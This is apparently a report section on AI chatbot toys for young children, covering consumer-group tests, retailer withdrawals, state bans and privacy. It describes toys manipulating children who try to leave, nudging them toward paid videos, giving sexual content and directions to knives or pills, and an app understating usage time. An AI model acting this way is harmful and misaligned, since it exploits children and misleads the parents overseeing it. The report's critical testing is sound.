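OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT, but toy companies have put its models into products for children as young as three. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket with a speaker zipped inside, appears to use OpenAI's models. It is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. When a child speaks, the toy's microphone records the words, software transcribes them, a language model generates a reply, and the speaker plays it.

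Talking toys are older than language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent a child's words to a server, which picked the most relevant of thousands of replies that writers had prepared. A toy with a language model generates a new reply each time, so nobody can check everything the toy might say before it goes on sale.

A child can hug a toy or take it to bed, and some toys have faces that change expression. Many children who use these toys cannot yet read, so a written notice that they are talking to AI does not help them, and a spoken one may mean little to a three-year-old. An adult usually buys the toy and accepts the privacy policy, but may not be in the room when the toy talks.

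### Tests by consumer groups

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy-safety report of the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of AI toys. Researchers bought four, but one could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult topics, told each toy they were leaving, and checked privacy features and parental controls. For toys with an age setting, they reported results with the age set to five.

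| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | FoloToy's Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of toy | Stuffed rocket, ages 3–12 | Wheeled robot with a screen, ages 5–10 | Teddy bear, no stated age |
| Objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Adult topics in long conversations | Refused | Conversations too short to test | Sexually explicit replies |
| Replies to a user who was leaving | Sometimes discouraging | Sometimes discouraging | A reminder that it would be there later |
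| When it listens | Whenever it is on | Whenever it is on, for a wake word | While someone presses its paw |

Kumma did worst on content but best on listening, so a single safety grade would hide that difference. In short conversations, it tended to give a little information about an adult topic and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, while running GPT-4o, it discussed sex in detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers had not mentioned. Miko 3 avoided this problem partly because it remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which limited how far a conversation could drift.

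In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after tests of Miko 3, a plush alien called Grem and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 27% of the responses were inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so the rate in ordinary use could differ.

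PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, summarised in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions for finding dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

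Researchers asked all of PIRG's questions, and some kept pressing the toys on sexual topics. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Nobody has measured how often children hear such replies in ordinary play. A parent could still reasonably object to a teddy bear that can give them.

### When a child wants to stop playing

Miko 3 did not always accept a goodbye. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", it displayed a scared expression, put its hands on its face and rocked from side to side, then suggested another activity. A text-only test such as AnthroBench would record the suggestion but not the expression or movements. Akbulut's list of human-like features includes faces and movement.

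When asked how it would feel if the user left, Miko 3 replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". The question invites this kind of answer, but a developer could train a robot to reply that it does not get sad. When a user was leaving, Curio's Grok said "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead.

Miko 3 also started a nursery-rhyme video when a researcher said "I want to play with my friends". Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this response was designed to win back a child's attention. It may have been a speech-recognition error, since the robot also sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a shooting game. In either case, a four-year-old might stay to watch the video.

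These examples resemble the clingy goodbyes from companion apps, but PIRG did not count them, so their rate can't be compared with the apps' 37%. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that by the 2026 tests Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation.

Miko 3 also rewarded children for coming back. Each day they played, they earned "gems" that they could exchange for digital stickers. Some of the toy's suggestions for what to do next led to videos that required a paid subscription. Mobile games commonly use these techniques, and they would work without any human-like features.

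### Makers and shops respond

FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after PIRG's 2025 report. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for breaking OpenAI's rules on protecting minors. FoloToy later changed Kumma after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025). The 2026 results suggest the changes helped.

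After PIRG's 2025 tests, Alilo also promised a "rigorous and detailed review" that December, but its bunny failed again in 2026. Suspending one toymaker does not prevent others from doing the same thing. In a follow-up investigation, PIRG signed up with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three platforms in under 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Most of the AI companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box.

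In November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). More than 150 child-safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that by 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Curio and Miko. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, but has not explained how it will decide. Fairplay said eBay had not taken similar action.

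Miko objects that its robot was safer than leading general-purpose models in the company's own tests, and that PIRG's 2026 report said the robot had the most consistent guardrails. Both the praise and the withdrawal can be reasonable, because a robot may reliably refuse to discuss sex and still encourage a five-year-old to think of it as a best friend.

### What children may believe

Murray and colleagues point out that AI toys can present themselves as having inner lives and returning a child's affection. A child playing with an ordinary doll has to imagine the doll's half of the friendship. Miko 3 comes with a card addressed to "Dear best buddy", and Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend".

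Adults carried out the toy tests, so the tests cannot establish whether children believe this. Epley's theory gives a reason to expect that many do, because small children know little about machines and so rely on what they know about people. But children also pretend, and a child who tucks a robot into bed might do the same with a stuffed rabbit. After some weeks of play, researchers could ask children whether the toy can be lonely in a cupboard and whether a stuffed rabbit can.

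More than 150 experts and groups, including the sociologist Sherry Turkle, endorsed Fairplay's 2025 warning against AI toys (Michigan Public, 2025). Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the US Senate that bots which interfere with the bond between young children and their caregivers have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". This prediction is based on theories of attachment. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) focuses instead on play, and argues that a good toy should be "90% kid and 10% toy". A toy rocket that proposes the next game does some of the inventing a child would otherwise do.

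### Possible benefits and two moratoria

A child-development expert interviewed for NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) sees real promise in the technology as well as a risk that it will crowd out human relationships. The most specific evidence of benefit comes from a study cited by Murray and colleagues, in which talking to a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. They add that researchers want specialised systems for particular educational goals, whereas current toys use general-purpose chatbots. A lesson also has a teacher and an end, so the result may not apply to a toy in a child's bedroom.

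Two American states have decided not to wait for better evidence:

- **California** will ban the manufacture and sale of certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. The governor approved the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), on 10 September.
- **New York** will ban the manufacture, distribution and sale of certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under for five years from 22 February 2027. The governor signed the law on 24 November.

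Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that California's approach is too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A ban on toys may do little harm to language learning, because it would presumably leave classroom software alone. Makers may also try to avoid the bans through labelling. The coalition that wrote to Amazon found many listings that promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age range as 16 to 18.

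### Coverage of the toy harms

The entries below are judgements, with "yes" and "in part" used as in the Character.AI table.

| Documented or feared harm | Weidinger (2023) | Akbulut | Zhang (Replika) | Díaz | Freire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit answers to a child | In part | No | In part | No | No |
| Directions to knives or matches | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Pressure to keep playing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
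| Poorer social development | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Collection of a child's data | In part | Yes | In part | No | In part |
| Recording of other people in the home | In part | No | No | No | No |

The taxonomies best cover toys that pressure children to keep playing, because companion apps put similar pressure on adults. They cover answers that are harmful only because the listener is a young child less well. If a child asks where to find knives and a toy says "in a kitchen drawer", the answer is correct, so categories for misinformation or misplaced trust do not fit. Weidinger's category for dangerous information does fit, although an adult could hear the same answer safely. Zhang's category of sexual misconduct fits an unwanted advance better than a toy bunny answering a child's question about sex.

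### Harm that takes years to appear

Every taxonomy has a category that could include poorer social development, but none would help a coder identify it. Weidinger's and Freire's categories cover people who lose a skill by relying on AI. A child who never learns to share a conversation has not lost that skill, so a coder would have no earlier ability to compare against. Akbulut's "degradation" and the fear of a lonely generation in Díaz's focus groups concern society as a whole, and neither offers a way to recognise the harm in an individual child.

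A useful category would name an ability, such as taking turns or coping with a friend who says no, and the age at which most children have it. Researchers could then follow children with and without AI toys. They would have to allow for differences between families, since parents who buy a $199 robot may differ from other parents in income or time to play.

The moratoria make such research harder because they produce no evidence of how the toys would have affected children. A three-year-old in California in January 2027 will be seven when the state's ban ends. But the ban only stops sales, and some families already own the toys, so researchers could start with those families.

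### A parent's consent

US law requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects data from a child under 13. FoloToy did not ask for consent before Kumma started talking. Consent may not mean much even when a company obtains it. Miko's privacy policy allows the company to share some information with advertising partners and others, without naming them, and to store biometric data for up to three years. Miko's app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour, and the time limits the company sold to parents did not apply to the robot.

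The taxonomies mostly assume that the user of a system also chose it. Akbulut's category for loss of privacy describes a user who confides too much. With a toy, the child confides but an adult has agreed to the terms, and the consequences for the child may last long after the child has forgotten the conversation. An incident form would need separate fields for the user and the person who consented.

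Parents can also learn too much about their child. Curio gives them full transcripts of the child's conversations with the toy. This is a sensible protection for a four-year-old, but a 12-year-old who was told the rocket is a buddy might not expect a parent to read about a crush or a quarrel at home.

### Other people in the room

Curio's Grok surprised PIRG's researchers by joining in their conversations, and once gave its opinion of another toy. It records whatever people say near it while it is on. Curio says it transcribes the recordings, deletes the audio promptly and keeps the transcripts for 90 days. The transcripts could include the words of a visiting child whose parents never agreed to the recording, or an argument between two adults in the kitchen. In the 2026 tests, the Ropet robotic pet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that the company claims prevents new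 photos.

Díaz and colleagues include indirect contact with AI, by which they mean coming across its output. Here, however, information passes from a bystander to a company. Hutiri's taxonomy of speech generators, which is not in the table, would apply if a criminal later obtained a recording and cloned the voice, but it would not cover the recording itself.

A fairly simple remedy is a button like the one in Kumma's paw. The toy records only while someone holds the button down, so it is much less likely to record a visitor by accident.
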